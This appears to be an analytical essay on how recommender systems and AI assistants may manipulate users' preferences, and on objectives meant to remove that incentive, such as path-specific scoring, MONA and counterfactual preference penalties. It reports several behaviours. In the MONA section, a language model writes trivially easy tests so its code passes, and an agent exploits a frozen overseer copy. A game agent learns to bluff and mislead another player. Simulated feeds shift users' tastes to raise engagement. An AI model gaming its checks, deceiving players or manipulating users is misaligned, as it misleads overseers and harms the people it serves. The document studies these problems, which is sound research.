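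The problem remains open in statistics. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes such effects as generally impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) sets out a standard assumption, that certain variables are independent across different hypothetical worlds, which no trial can check directly. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) instead redefines path-specific effects so that data can determine them even with a recanting witness, but a designer who trained on the new quantity would have to show that it also removes the incentive.

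A simulation avoids this difficulty because a programmer can run the same simulated reader through both first days with the same random draws. For real users, Farquhar and colleagues rely on the three approximations. Each cuts the path from the action to the tastes, which removes the control incentive even if the forecast is inaccurate. A poor forecast can still make the feed's recommendations worse, or lead it to favour manipulative choices for other reasons, as in Armstrong and Gorman's example of the mace.

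### When influence is the whole job

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests path-specific training on two small games. In the first, a player is strong nine times in ten and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the move and decides whether to attack. A weak player gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for not being attacked. The opponent attacks anyone who retreats, so a weak player does better by defending to appear strong. During path-specific training, the player's move had no effect on the opponent's decision, so bluffing gained nothing and the player learned to retreat when weak.

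In the second game, one player knows a number and the other has to bet on it. The first player usually scores when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can score more by misleading the other player. It can score only by influencing the bet. Path-specific training removed that influence, including the influence of honest reports, so the player learned nothing. An alternative method checked each new policy for deception and rejected the deceptive ones, and it found the best honest policy in both games. It needed a safe policy to start from and had to check every possible situation, which is feasible in games this small.

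The second game shows a risk for any system whose purpose is to change its user. If the designer of a maths tutor classed the pupil's knowledge as delicate, the tutor would get no credit for teaching. The designer would have to separate the pupil's knowledge from their tastes and opinions, and it isn't obvious how to do that for a news feed.

A more recent method cuts many more routes and replaces them with a human forecast. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system to maximise only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. They prove that such a system has no control incentive over any later state or reward. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivially easy tests. With the new method,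 it scored lower on the measured reward but higher on a separate set of good tests. The model's own tests correspond to the reader's tastes in a feed, because both are standards that the system can lower in an earlier step.

They regard the feed scored by readers' original opinions as a special case, but their method has a different weakness. It doesn't prevent harmful behaviour that earns reward within one step, such as flattering the user, and the system can still gain by misleading the overseer. The approval also has to come from a forecast, because when they based it on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the agent learned to exploit the copy. For a feed, the overseer would have to judge whether today's items will be good for the reader in the long run, including any effect on the reader's tastes, which is the judgement the path-specific objective was designed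 to avoid.

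## The simulated recommender penalised for unnatural shifts in taste

Path-specific scoring and MONA both stop a feed from earning anything through the tastes it creates. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell keep ordinary engagement in the score, so the feed can still gain this way. To offset that gain, they give extra credit for items that would also have suited the user's original preferences and the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations. They call the change in tastes under random recommendations a natural preference shift.

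No platform records either kind of preference, so half of the method is a way of estimating them from logs.

### Getting tastes out of a log

A log contains the slates (lists of items) that an old recommender showed each user, and the item the user picked from each slate. To get from picks to tastes, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues assume a choice model, which is a formula for how likely a user with given tastes is to pick each item. They use a version of the conditional logit model from economics:

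P(pick x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β × x·u),

where u stands for the user's tastes, x for the item's features, and x·u for the item's value to the user. The number β measures consistency. At β = 0 the user ignores value altogether, and at a high β the user nearly always picks one of the best items on offer. The estimation then has four steps.

1. Train a network on histories of slates and picks. It outputs a spread of probabilities over the user's current tastes, which the choice model converts into a predicted pick. The network only ever gets feedback on picks, but it has to represent tastes in order to predict them.
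2. Train another network to work backwards from later slates and picks to the tastes the user had at the first step.
3. Train a third network to reconstruct each user's actual history from the estimate in step 2, so that it learns how tastes develop from a given start.
4. Put a different recommender in place of the old one. Draw a slate from it, simulate a pick, add both to the imagined history and repeat. The average over many such histories is an estimate of the tastes this user would have had.

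The backwards step is there because the old recommender has already influenced the users in the log. If it had pushed some of them to extremes, a forecast that started from their present tastes would treat those extremes as natural.

No log contains the same user under two recommenders, so step 4 assumes that the patterns from step 3 hold for slates the user never saw. The method also recovers only a user's starting tastes, not other parts of their starting state that affect how tastes move, such as what they expected the feed to show them.

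### The three-term objective

The penalty compares how much the chosen items are worth to the user as they now are with how much the same items would be worth under some set of "safe" tastes:

D = Σ E[x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t(safe)], summed over the steps t.

For ten days of clips in the invented feed, D is 74 − 20 = 54. D can be negative when the items suit the safe tastes better than the current ones, even though Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call it a distance.

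They use two sets of safe tastes, the original and the natural. Let E, O and N be the total value of the chosen items by current, original and natural preferences, and let ν₁ and ν₂ be the weights on the two penalties. The training score is then

E − ν₁(E − O) − ν₂(E − N) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E + ν₁O + ν₂N.

Subtracting the penalties therefore amounts to taking a weighted sum of three scores. The experiments weight all three equally, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. (The pseudocode in the appendix adds D where the text subtracts it, apparently by a slip. Anyone who implemented the pseudocode as printed would reward shifts in taste.)

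Carroll, Dragan and colleagues add N to O as a hedge, because a system that maximised O alone might try to keep people's tastes static, which they don't want. N rewards changes that would have happened anyway. For the reader who would have tired of analysis after five days, O and N add up to 80 whether the recommender shows analysis throughout or switches to clips on the sixth day, so the choice depends on engagement, which is higher if it switches.

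Engagement can also outweigh the other two terms. With a baseline that leaves tastes alone, ten days of analysis in the original example score 50 + 50 + 50 = 150 and ten days of clips score 74 + 20 + 20 = 114, so the penalised feed shows analysis. If the first day of clips raised their value to the reader from 2 to 14 instead of 8, clips would score 6 on the first day and 14 + 2 + 2 = 18 on each of the other nine, a total of 168. Any value above 12 would make clips outscore analysis. Scoring by counterfactual preferences alone would give clips 20 points however strong the habit became. The designer could get the same protection here by choosing weights that add up to 1, since E then drops out of the formula.

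### Tastes on a circle

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users because testing the method requires users who react to a new recommender and whose true tastes the experimenter knows. Tastes and items are directions on a circle, divided into 36 steps of 10 degrees. An item is worth 1 if it points the same way as the user's taste, 0 if it is at right angles to it, and −1 if it points the opposite way. Every user starts with tastes near 130°.

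Users are more predictable when their tastes lie near 80° or 270° on the circle, where the consistency β peaks at 1 and 4 respectively. They pick suitable items more reliably there, which means more engagement, so a recommender can gain by moving users to 270°. The experimenters built in this incentive on purpose, and they warn that some real settings may not have one.

The users' tastes drift towards whatever is convenient, an idea adapted from a theory of chosen preferences that Bernheim and other economists published in 2021. After each slate, a user expects the most common items in it to be even more common in future slates. If jazz is twice as common as folk in the current slate, for example, the user expects it to be eight times as common from now on. The user then tends to adopt tastes that such slates would satisfy, while giving some weight to the tastes they already have.

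The logs consist of 10,000 histories of ten steps each, three quarters for training and the rest for checking predictions. The new recommenders choose at each step among six slates, each concentrated on a different part of the circle. Some are myopic, meaning they maximise only the score of the current step. The others use reinforcement learning to maximise the score over the whole episode.

### Results with full knowledge of the users

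In the first round, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the experimenters computed the penalties from the true rules for how those users' tastes changed. Any failure would therefore be due to the objective rather than poor estimates.

| Recommender | Engagement | By original preferences | By natural shifts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic, unpenalised | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
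| Reinforcement learning, unpenalised | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning gathers the users into one region of the circle and gets the most engagement. Its score of −0.08 by original preferences means the items users end up picking are, on average, roughly at right angles to what they wanted at the start. Its score by natural shifts is negative because the same users mostly drift to the other region under random slates. The unpenalised myopic recommender optimises only for the current step, but it also pushes users in the same direction as reinforcement learning, to a lesser extent.

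The penalised version of reinforcement learning leaves users' tastes much closer to where they began and to where they would have drifted naturally. Engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% loss that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe as slight, though few platforms would agree. The recommendations also suit users' original tastes (6.21) better than their tastes at the time (5.28). To some extent, the system is serving people as they used to be, which is a milder form of the problem with frozen opinions.

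Carroll, Dragan and colleagues treat the sum of the three measures as a better proxy for true value than any one of them, and the penalised systems trained on that same sum. Its rise from 6.33 to 16.05 is therefore good evidence that the optimisation worked, but it is evidence that users are better off only to the extent that original and natural preferences are the right standards. The paper's graphs of where users' tastes end up provide a partly separate check. The penalised system looks less alarming in them, but that is a judgement by eye.

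### Training in a learned simulator

A real designer doesn't know how users' tastes change, and a half-trained recommender could harm real users by experimenting on them. In the second round, the recommenders therefore trained on the user model learned from the logs. The experimenters then scored them twice, once using the simulation's true rules and once using the learned model. A real platform could compute only the second score.

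| Reinforcement learning system | True total | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpenalised, trained on the true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Unpenalised, trained in the learned simulator | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on the true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Penalised, trained in the learned simulator | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty survives the move well. Training in the simulator costs the penalised system only 3% of its true total.

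The estimates are worse at measuring harm. They put the total for the unpenalised system from the simulator at 7.17, more than twice the true total of 3.36. Most of the error is in the natural-shift term, which is estimated at 1.48 but is actually −1.83. The other two terms are off by about half a point combined. A designer who relied on the estimate would believe that the feed's picks suited users' natural tastes fairly well, when they ran against them. The natural-shift term is the counterfactual part of the calculation, so the least reliable part is the counterfactual one, and its error makes the more manipulative system look safer.

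Carroll, Dragan and colleagues emphasise that the estimates rank the systems in the right order. The estimates do correctly place both penalised systems far ahead of both unpenalised ones, which is the most important comparison. But they reverse the order of the two penalised systems, giving the one trained in the simulator a higher estimate even though its true total is lower. The gap is small, but this is the error to expect when the same simulator is used to train a system and to evaluate it. The estimates seem accurate enough to catch a gross failure, but not to choose between two careful designs.

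### A wrong choice model and a narrow log

Everything above assumes that the designer knows the choice model. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argue that some such assumption is almost unavoidable, because the standard algorithm for learning hidden states and behaviour together requires simple, linear dynamics and a known number of hidden variables. They tested the effect of a wrong assumption by giving the networks incorrect values of β around the circle. Predictions of current and original tastes stayed close to the best possible with the true rules, but became worse as the error grew. Wrong choice models also predicted picks less well. Since picks are observable, a designer could compare several candidate models and keep the one that predicts them best.

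The test was mild. The wrong choice model had the right formula with the wrong numbers, and the results cover only the prediction of tastes. They don't include a penalised recommender trained under a wrong choice model.

A model can also predict users' picks well and still infer the wrong tastes, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose a reader choosing between a clip and an article picks the clip 73% of the time. The formula fits this equally well if β is 1 and the clip is worth 1 point more to the reader, or if β is 4 and the clip is worth a quarter of a point more. More data on the same choice can't show which is right, yet the penalty D is measured in those points, so it could differ by a factor of four. The simulation avoids this particular problem because all its users have tastes of the same strength, whereas the strength of real people's tastes varies.

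The simulated logs were also unusually informative. In half of the histories, the old recommender showed a uniform random slate 80% of the time, so the data already largely covered the conditions that define natural shifts. In the other half, it picked concentrated slates at random. As the appendix describes them, neither procedure took account of what the user had picked before. A real feed relies mostly on past choices, so its logs contain few people who were shown things they seemed unlikely to want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues hope that platforms have data from many different past policies.

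A narrow feed may keep people from learning their own tastes, as well as hiding those tastes from the analyst. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) develops a theory in which consumers learn what they like by consuming, and this learning can fail when they mostly encounter similar things. A reader who never came across analysis may not know that they would enjoy it, in which case their picks can't reveal that taste. Ratings have a further defect, described in *Recommender Systems, Ground Truth, and Preference Pollution* (2022). A system's recommendations influence the ratings people give after consuming an item, and later systems treat those ratings as the truth about what people like.

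### Later work on real platforms

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues designed the method so that it could run on real logs. Recent studies supply parts of it.

The most basic requirement is a record of what users wanted at the start, and even that may be missing. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audits a mobile news app with logs from January to June 2026. New users have to state their interests when they join, which is about as direct a measure of their original preferences as a designer could get. They can revise these interests later, but the available table holds only each user's current profile, without a full history of the revisions. The recommendation logs also don't cover everything users saw in the app. Keeping the old profiles would take little effort and would allow a check on step 2 that the simulation can't provide.

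*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) also trains a recommender against a learned model of users, as in the second round above, but to raise engagement, not to limit shifts in taste. To test whether the model responds to changes in preference, the researchers took users who strongly liked some category and altered their histories, for instance by turning five-star ratings into one-star ratings. The simulated engagement changed accordingly. This tests the model's sensitivity but not its accuracy, since nobody knows how those users would have behaved with the altered histories. The new recommender collected the most reward over ten simulated turns, but the learned model assigned that reward. The gap between 7.17 and 3.36 is a reason for caution about such scores, and the researchers describe their model as a useful proxy, not an oracle.

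*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the full pipeline. The researchers fitted a model to 35 days of Netflix viewing by about two million US users. A network estimates each user's current preferences from their viewing history, and a logit formula uses those preferences to predict the user's choice among some 7,000 titles, with a bonus for titles that Netflix recommended. The researchers could separate this bonus from the viewer's own taste because Netflix's recommender includes some random exploration. In the model, replacing the recommender with a random one lowered engagement by 16%.

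They also checked the model against an experiment, which Carroll, Dragan and colleagues could not do. For five weeks, each of eight groups of about a million users saw more of one category of title and less of others. The model's predictions of which titles would gain or lose viewers had a correlation of 0.86 with the results.

That result supports using logit models and learned preference states at scale. It doesn't validate a forecast of tastes, because the study reports engagement and diversity of viewing and doesn't track how preferences would change under the random recommender. The model itself poses another obstacle, because an estimate of counterfactual preferences has to separate two explanations for what people watch. Someone who watches one crime series and then another may have liked crime all along, or the first series may have given them the taste. Under random recommendations,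 the first kind of viewer would still look for crime series, while the second might never start watching them. Zielnicki and colleagues argue that the exploration helps to identify the effect of past viewing on later choices, but say they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating these two explanations.

### Random recommendations as "no recommender"

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' ideal is a user who has access to all content, can take all of it in, and is free to decide how their own preferences develop. Nobody can collect data from such a user. The researchers don't claim that random recommendations are natural, but these at least remove the recommender's agency, including its power to give people a false idea of what else is available.

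The approximation is much better in the simulation than it could be elsewhere. A slate there is a distribution over the whole circle, so a uniform slate offers everything. On Netflix, 25 random titles would be about a third of one per cent of the catalogue. Zielnicki and colleagues also estimate that recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they watch it, so a random slate steers people towards the titles on it.

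This is a serious problem for tastes that a single exposure can change. In the invented feed, a random recommender would show clips on half the days and almost certainly convert the reader to them within ten days, so the reader's "natural" preferences favour clips. Averaged over the random draws, ten days of clips earn about 68 points by those preferences and ten days of analysis about 18. The three-term objective then gives clips 74 + 20 + 68 = 162 and analysis 50 + 50 + 18 = 118. The penalised feed therefore switches the reader to clips, because the term meant to discourage the switch favours clips by about 50 points, while the other two terms together favour analysis by 6.

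Something similar happens in the model in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*. When its platform makes a random recommendation every 18 steps, the opinions of users who are still clicking drift suddenly.

A random feed also reproduces any bias in its catalogue. If four in five uploads are outrage clips, about four in five random recommendations will be too, and creators may have made those clips because an engagement-driven feed promoted them. The simulation doesn't have this bias because its content is spread evenly around the circle.

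Carroll, Dragan and colleagues assume that users choose an item from every slate, which they call unrealistic and easy to relax. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, simulated a news platform whose users can quit. Random recommendations hardly changed their political beliefs, but users clicked on only 17% of items, compared with about 60% under an ordinary recommender, and all 1,000 had left by about the eightieth step. Their beliefs were stable partly because beliefs in this model change little until a user trusts the platform. Once every user has left, a random baseline provides no further information about their tastes on the platform, and the designer would have to model what people do elsewhere.

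*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on real users in India, run with a video platform similar to TikTok. For a month, the platform replaced the personalised feed of two million randomly chosen users with random posts, while six million others kept the usual feed. Users given random posts spent 35% less time on the platform. Those who had previously seen the most hateful posts about minorities cut back their viewing most, and reported spending more time on other apps. The month of random posts therefore partly exposed users to other apps' recommenders instead.

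With random recommendations, the average number of hateful posts that people saw fell by 27%. But users who had seen the fewest such posts before the experiment saw about 13 in the month, compared with 10 for similar users with the usual personalised feed. If the extra posts changed what these users liked, a penalty that takes random recommendations as the natural baseline would treat the change as safe.

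Kalra found no detectable difference in political attitudes between the two groups afterwards, and the survey was large enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points. Over a month on this platform, a natural-shift penalty on political attitudes would therefore have had almost nothing to penalise. Both groups had used the personalised feed until the experiment began, so the experiment can't show whether the feed had already shaped their attitudes.

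## The user whose preferences should change

Even if a platform knew exactly what each user would have preferred without its influence, it would still have to decide whether to serve those preferences. Suppose the reader of the invented feed sees an outrage clip by accident on the first day, and from then on values a day of clips at 8 and a day of analysis at 1. Counterfactual scoring still counts analysis at 5 and clips at 2, so the feed shows analysis for the remaining nine days. By the reader's new tastes, those days are worth 9 points, while nine days of clips would have been worth 72.

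The reader could fairly complain that the feed is serving preferences they no longer have. The designer could answer that letting the feed earn 8 points a day from changed readers would reward it for changing them.

A different scoring rule avoids part of this conflict. The feed could score 5 points for a day of whatever the reader now likes best, and less for anything else. The 5 points match what a day of analysis would have scored with the unchanged reader. The feed then shows clips to the reader who saw one by accident. Converting a reader on purpose scores only 2 + 9 × 5 = 47 points over ten days, compared with 50 for showing analysis throughout. But this rule gives the feed no reason to cause a change that the reader would welcome. It also relies on the assumption that a taste deserves to be served once the reader has it, whatever produced it.

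### A model with many reward functions

Carroll, Foote and colleagues built a formal model for such questions, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, specifies the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function. The dynamic version adds a set of cognitive states θ for the person. A cognitive state covers everything that affects how the person evaluates the system's behaviour, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another.

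Any of these reward functions can score any step. For instance, Bob's present reward function assigns a value to showing him a conspiracy theory next year, even if he will be a different sort of person by then.

One could instead treat the person's cognitive state as part of the state of the world and keep a single reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reply that the designer still has to decide which cognitive state to score each step by. The obvious choice, the person's cognitive state at that step, is equivalent to real-time scoring.

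A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. If some policy is best according to all of them, it is natural to call it optimal. In an ambiguous situation, the designer has to choose which of these reward functions should count.

Real-time scoring can go wrong even when there is no ambiguity. Suppose a person values inaction at 5 and a nudge at 0, but after a nudge values them at 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction both before and after the nudge. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 50 in real time, while nudging nine times and then stopping scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

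### Bob and Charlie

The example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, is normatively ambiguous. At first he values a step without conspiracy theories at 10 and a step with one at −100, and he applies those values even to a future in which he has become a believer. As a believer he values the same steps at −100 and 100, and wants the theories to keep coming even if he should lose interest. Each conspiracy theory makes him a believer or keeps him one, and each step without one returns him to his original state. Over ten steps the totals are:

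| Scoring rule | No conspiracy theories | A conspiracy theory at every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | 100 | 800 |
| Original preferences, if Bob starts as a sceptic | 100 | −1,000 |
| Original preferences, if Bob starts as a believer | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Under real-time scoring, the best policy is to convert him. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a more general result for simple settings with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. Every optimal policy makes the change if the system plans far enough ahead and the average real-time score after the change is higher than the best average without it.

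A defender of real-time scoring could object that −100 is too small a penalty. If Bob truly minds becoming a believer, his score for the first exposure should be low enough to outweigh everything he gains later. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding up their scores assumes that a point means the same to both.

Scoring by original preferences protects Bob if he starts as a sceptic, but if another platform has already converted him, it rewards the system for keeping him converted. If he later lost interest, the system would pull him back against his wishes at the time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term for societies that get stuck with a set of values. Relearning Bob's preferences every month may not help, since a converted Bob will ask to stay as he is.

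The other example is Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. The developer learns a preference model from Charlie's views at the start and trains the chatbot to maximise it over long simulated conversations. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will tend to encourage them, even if he was about to question them himself. Counterfactual scoring would take that questioning into account. But if Charlie would have questioned them only with a therapist's help, and the baseline is no therapy, counterfactual scoring also rewards the chatbot for encouraging them.

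### Eight objectives

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose evaluation counts. Two more of their examples show how these differ.

The first example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He doesn't pursue it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and values each further step at −10.

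In the second, a reader at first prefers clickbait to news. Clickbait then leaves the reader disillusioned with the whole service, and they value everything it recommends less. The baseline is to show news.

| Objective | How it scores each step | Bob | Derek | Clickbait reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | By the user's preferences at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Shows news until the last step |
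| Final | By the user's preferences at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | Shows news |
| Original | By the user's preferences at the start | Keeps him as he started | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait |
| Counterfactual ("natural shifts") | By the preferences the user would have had at that step without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait |
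| Constrained real-time | In real time, allowing only policies that leave the user's preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |
| Myopic | By present preferences, ignoring all later steps | Keeps him as it finds him | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait until the reader is disillusioned |
| Privileged | By one reward function that the designer has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
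| ParetoUD | By every reward function the user could have, none of which may rate the policy below inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |

Like real-time scoring, final and myopic scoring have a rough counterpart in practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final scoring if each word counts as a step, because people judge an answer after reading it and the answer may have swayed them. It resembles myopic scoring if each whole answer counts as a step.

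Constrained real-time scoring and ParetoUD do well in all three examples, but only by recommending the baseline every time.

### Scoring by how the user would have changed anyway

The "natural shifts" row is counterfactual preference learning with inaction as the baseline. In symbols, the score of a course of events is

Σ over t of Σ over θ of P(θ_t = θ | baseline) × R_θ(s_t, a_t).

For each step t, the method averages the values the person would assign, in each possible cognitive state, to what actually happened, weighting each state by its probability under the baseline.

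The method works for Bob. Without the system he stays a sceptic, so every conspiracy theory it shows him counts as −100. If he starts as a believer, the method can also help him become a sceptic again, because in this example he recovers as soon as the system stops showing him theories. A system that plans the whole course scores the first step by the believer's preferences and the rest by the sceptic's, so it shows him one more theory and then stops.

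This solution fails if the system replans at every step. Each new plan starts from Bob as he is now and again scores the first step by a believer's preferences. The system keeps planning to show him one last theory, but after showing it, it replans and shows him another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues list this among their results for systems that replan.

Averaging causes a different problem when the future without the system is uncertain. Suppose Bob lives among conspiracy theorists and would have had a 40% chance of joining them by now. A step without conspiracy theories then scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, and a step with one scores −0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = −20. The system therefore shows him the theory, although he would more likely have remained a sceptic. It needs evidence about whether this particular Bob would have joined them, which the average doesn't provide.

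The method fails for Derek even if every estimate is exact. Without the assistant he would never have become a poet and found out that he dislikes it. Counterfactual scoring therefore uses the ambitious Derek's preferences throughout, and the assistant keeps urging him to write while he values every step at −10. The clickbait reader would also never have become disillusioned if shown news instead, so the counterfactual reader still likes clickbait and the system keeps showing it. In both cases the baseline leaves out the experience that changed the person's mind. It likewise left out the user's instruction about family dinners, which the user gave only after the assistant had moved one.

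The assistant gains nothing from Derek's unhappiness as such, so it has no control incentive over his feelings. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use a broader definition that counts side effects. They say an objective gives an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have under inaction. Counterfactual scoring creates this incentive in Derek's case.

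Another example shows what the method gives up. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she will be tired again. The values and the effects of the actions are the same as in Bob's case. Under counterfactual scoring, the trainer never nudges her, because without it she would have stayed tired on the couch.

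Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. The two situations have identical structures, so no objective that uses only their structure can do both. Carroll, Foote and colleagues rate leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess, since it may be paternalistic. But if Bob and Diana do call for different treatment, the reason must be something the reward functions don't include.

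### Requiring every self to agree

The researchers propose ParetoUD as a way to allow some influence without judging which kinds are legitimate. It first keeps only the policies that score at least as well as inaction under every reachable reward function. It then picks one for which no other remaining policy scores at least as well under all of those reward functions and better under at least one.

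The proposal works well for Taylor, who is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. As a cook, Taylor would prefer cooking, and as a teacher, teaching, but both possible selves agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. For Bob, Derek and Diana, at least one reward function rates any influence as worse than none, so the system does nothing. Adding more possible selves to the model adds more reward functions that can each rule out an influence.

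So every objective in the table either permits influence that people would probably reject or risks being too cautious to be useful. The privileged objective avoids both problems only if the designer already knows which reward function is right. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that designers have to trade off the two risks, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count. Their examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. They also assume that the designer already knows all the reward functions and how they change.

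### Wanting to like mushrooms

Ashton and Franklin think that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because a recommender may cause both in the same way. It's also necessary to know the user's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Without help, that author would go on disliking mushrooms, so a recipe app scored by counterfactual preferences would lose points for every mushroom dish it suggested, even if the suggestions were helping the author learn to like them.

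Ashton and Franklin also distinguish between wanting a different preference and wanting to acquire it in a particular way. People usually approve when their preferences change through knowledge and experience they have sought out, and usually object when somebody else changes them without permission. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) therefore separate preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation.

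Some evidence suggests that users have such preferences about AI. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed systems that advance a position and try to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. But these views are about influence in general, and someone who holds them might still want an AI to help them enjoy exercise. Some respondents did attach exceptions to their other wishes, such as "unless expressly requested".

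Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict its effects on users should ask for their consent first, much as a film's classification warns viewers before they watch. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it had inferred that someone likes 1970s musicals, that person could say whether this fits their broader preferences, and the system could treat a mistaken inference as an anomaly.

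Bob's case shows the difficulty with both ideas. Whether he is a sceptic or a believer, he would refuse to be converted to the other view, so his meta-preferences change along with his preferences. Asking first protects him only because the system asks before he changes. Like scoring by original preferences, it defers to the user's earlier self, so it would also respect a refusal from Bob if somebody else had already converted him, or from Diana when she is tired.

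Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could try to change meta-preferences too. They expect these to be more stable: a fast-food restaurant may change what you want for lunch without changing your wish to be healthy, which may take something like a chronic illness to change. They leave open how easily a recommender could do it. Greater stability would slow a system down, but a system scored by the user's current meta-preferences still has an incentive to change them, just as a feed scored by current tastes has an incentive to change those tastes. Scoring the system by preferences about meta-preferences would create the same kind of incentive at that level.

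To remove that incentive, the designer has to use the meta-preferences the user had at the start or would have had without the system. I therefore don't think meta-preferences can replace counterfactual scoring, but they can improve it if the designer estimates what the user would have wanted to become as well as what they would have liked. This version rewards the recipe app for its mushroom dishes and gives a feed nothing for persuading Bob that he should want to believe. Like any score that counts such wishes, it also brings back a control incentive over the user's real tastes. The designer has to rely on the estimate of what the user wanted to become to keep the system from changing those tastes in ways the user wouldn't have wanted.

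### The better-informed self

The baseline could also be what the person would want under better conditions, instead of what they would want without the system. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed judging things as an ideal observer would, and thought such an observer would have to be omniscient. Richard Brandt described a somewhat more human observer who was informed, imaginative, impartial and calm. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested aiming at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

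A well-informed baseline would help with some of the examples. A reader who knew how clickbait turns out would probably choose news, and Bob would presumably reject the conspiracy theories if he understood the evidence. But the baseline doesn't settle Derek's case. He wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, so telling him that it will gives him no reason to change his mind.

It is also much harder to estimate. A platform can at least show some users random recommendations and observe how they respond, but it has no omniscient users to observe. Carroll, Foote and colleagues regard these ideal states as unreachable in practice, and doubt that a person has one true reward function behind the changing ones.

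What a user would have preferred without the system is a poor baseline when the user has what philosophers call adaptive preferences, formed by adjusting to the options available. Someone whose job applications have all been rejected may stop wanting a better job. A careers assistant scored by what this person would have wanted without it scores no higher for raising their hopes, so the method preserves the effects of the rejections. But adaptation can also be reasonable. Someone who can no longer run and has come to prefer swimming doesn't need a system to restore the old preference. Counterfactual scoring treats these two people alike because both would have had their adapted preferences without the system.

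This seems to me the best argument against treating counterfactual preferences as the final measure of what is good for a user. They show what a particular system has added to a person's development, but the rest of that development may have gone badly. The argument is weaker against using them to decide how to reward a system. A feed that isn't rewarded for satisfying tastes it created has less incentive to create bad ones, even if the user's other tastes were formed in questionable ways.

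### Endorsement on reflection

Several recent proposals evaluate a change in preferences by whether the person endorses it on reflection. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) respond to Carroll, Foote and colleagues by objecting that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable. Their system maximises an estimate of the user's well-being, subject to limits they call meta-preferences.

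One limit is reflective endorsement. When the person looks back at the end of the period, their dissatisfaction with what happened must not exceed a set tolerance. On its own, this would not protect Bob, because a converted Bob would look back with satisfaction. As with final scoring, the system can pass by changing the person who judges the outcome.

A second limit, bounded influence, uses the counterfactual again. It compares the user's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, and caps the gap both at each step and in total over time. A low enough cap would stop Bob's conversion, but it would also stop Diana's workout.

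The formula also compares averages, which can hide a change. Suppose a feed pushes a moderate reader to the far left or the far right with equal probability. The reader's expected position is still the centre, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full distribution of possible outcomes would avoid this.

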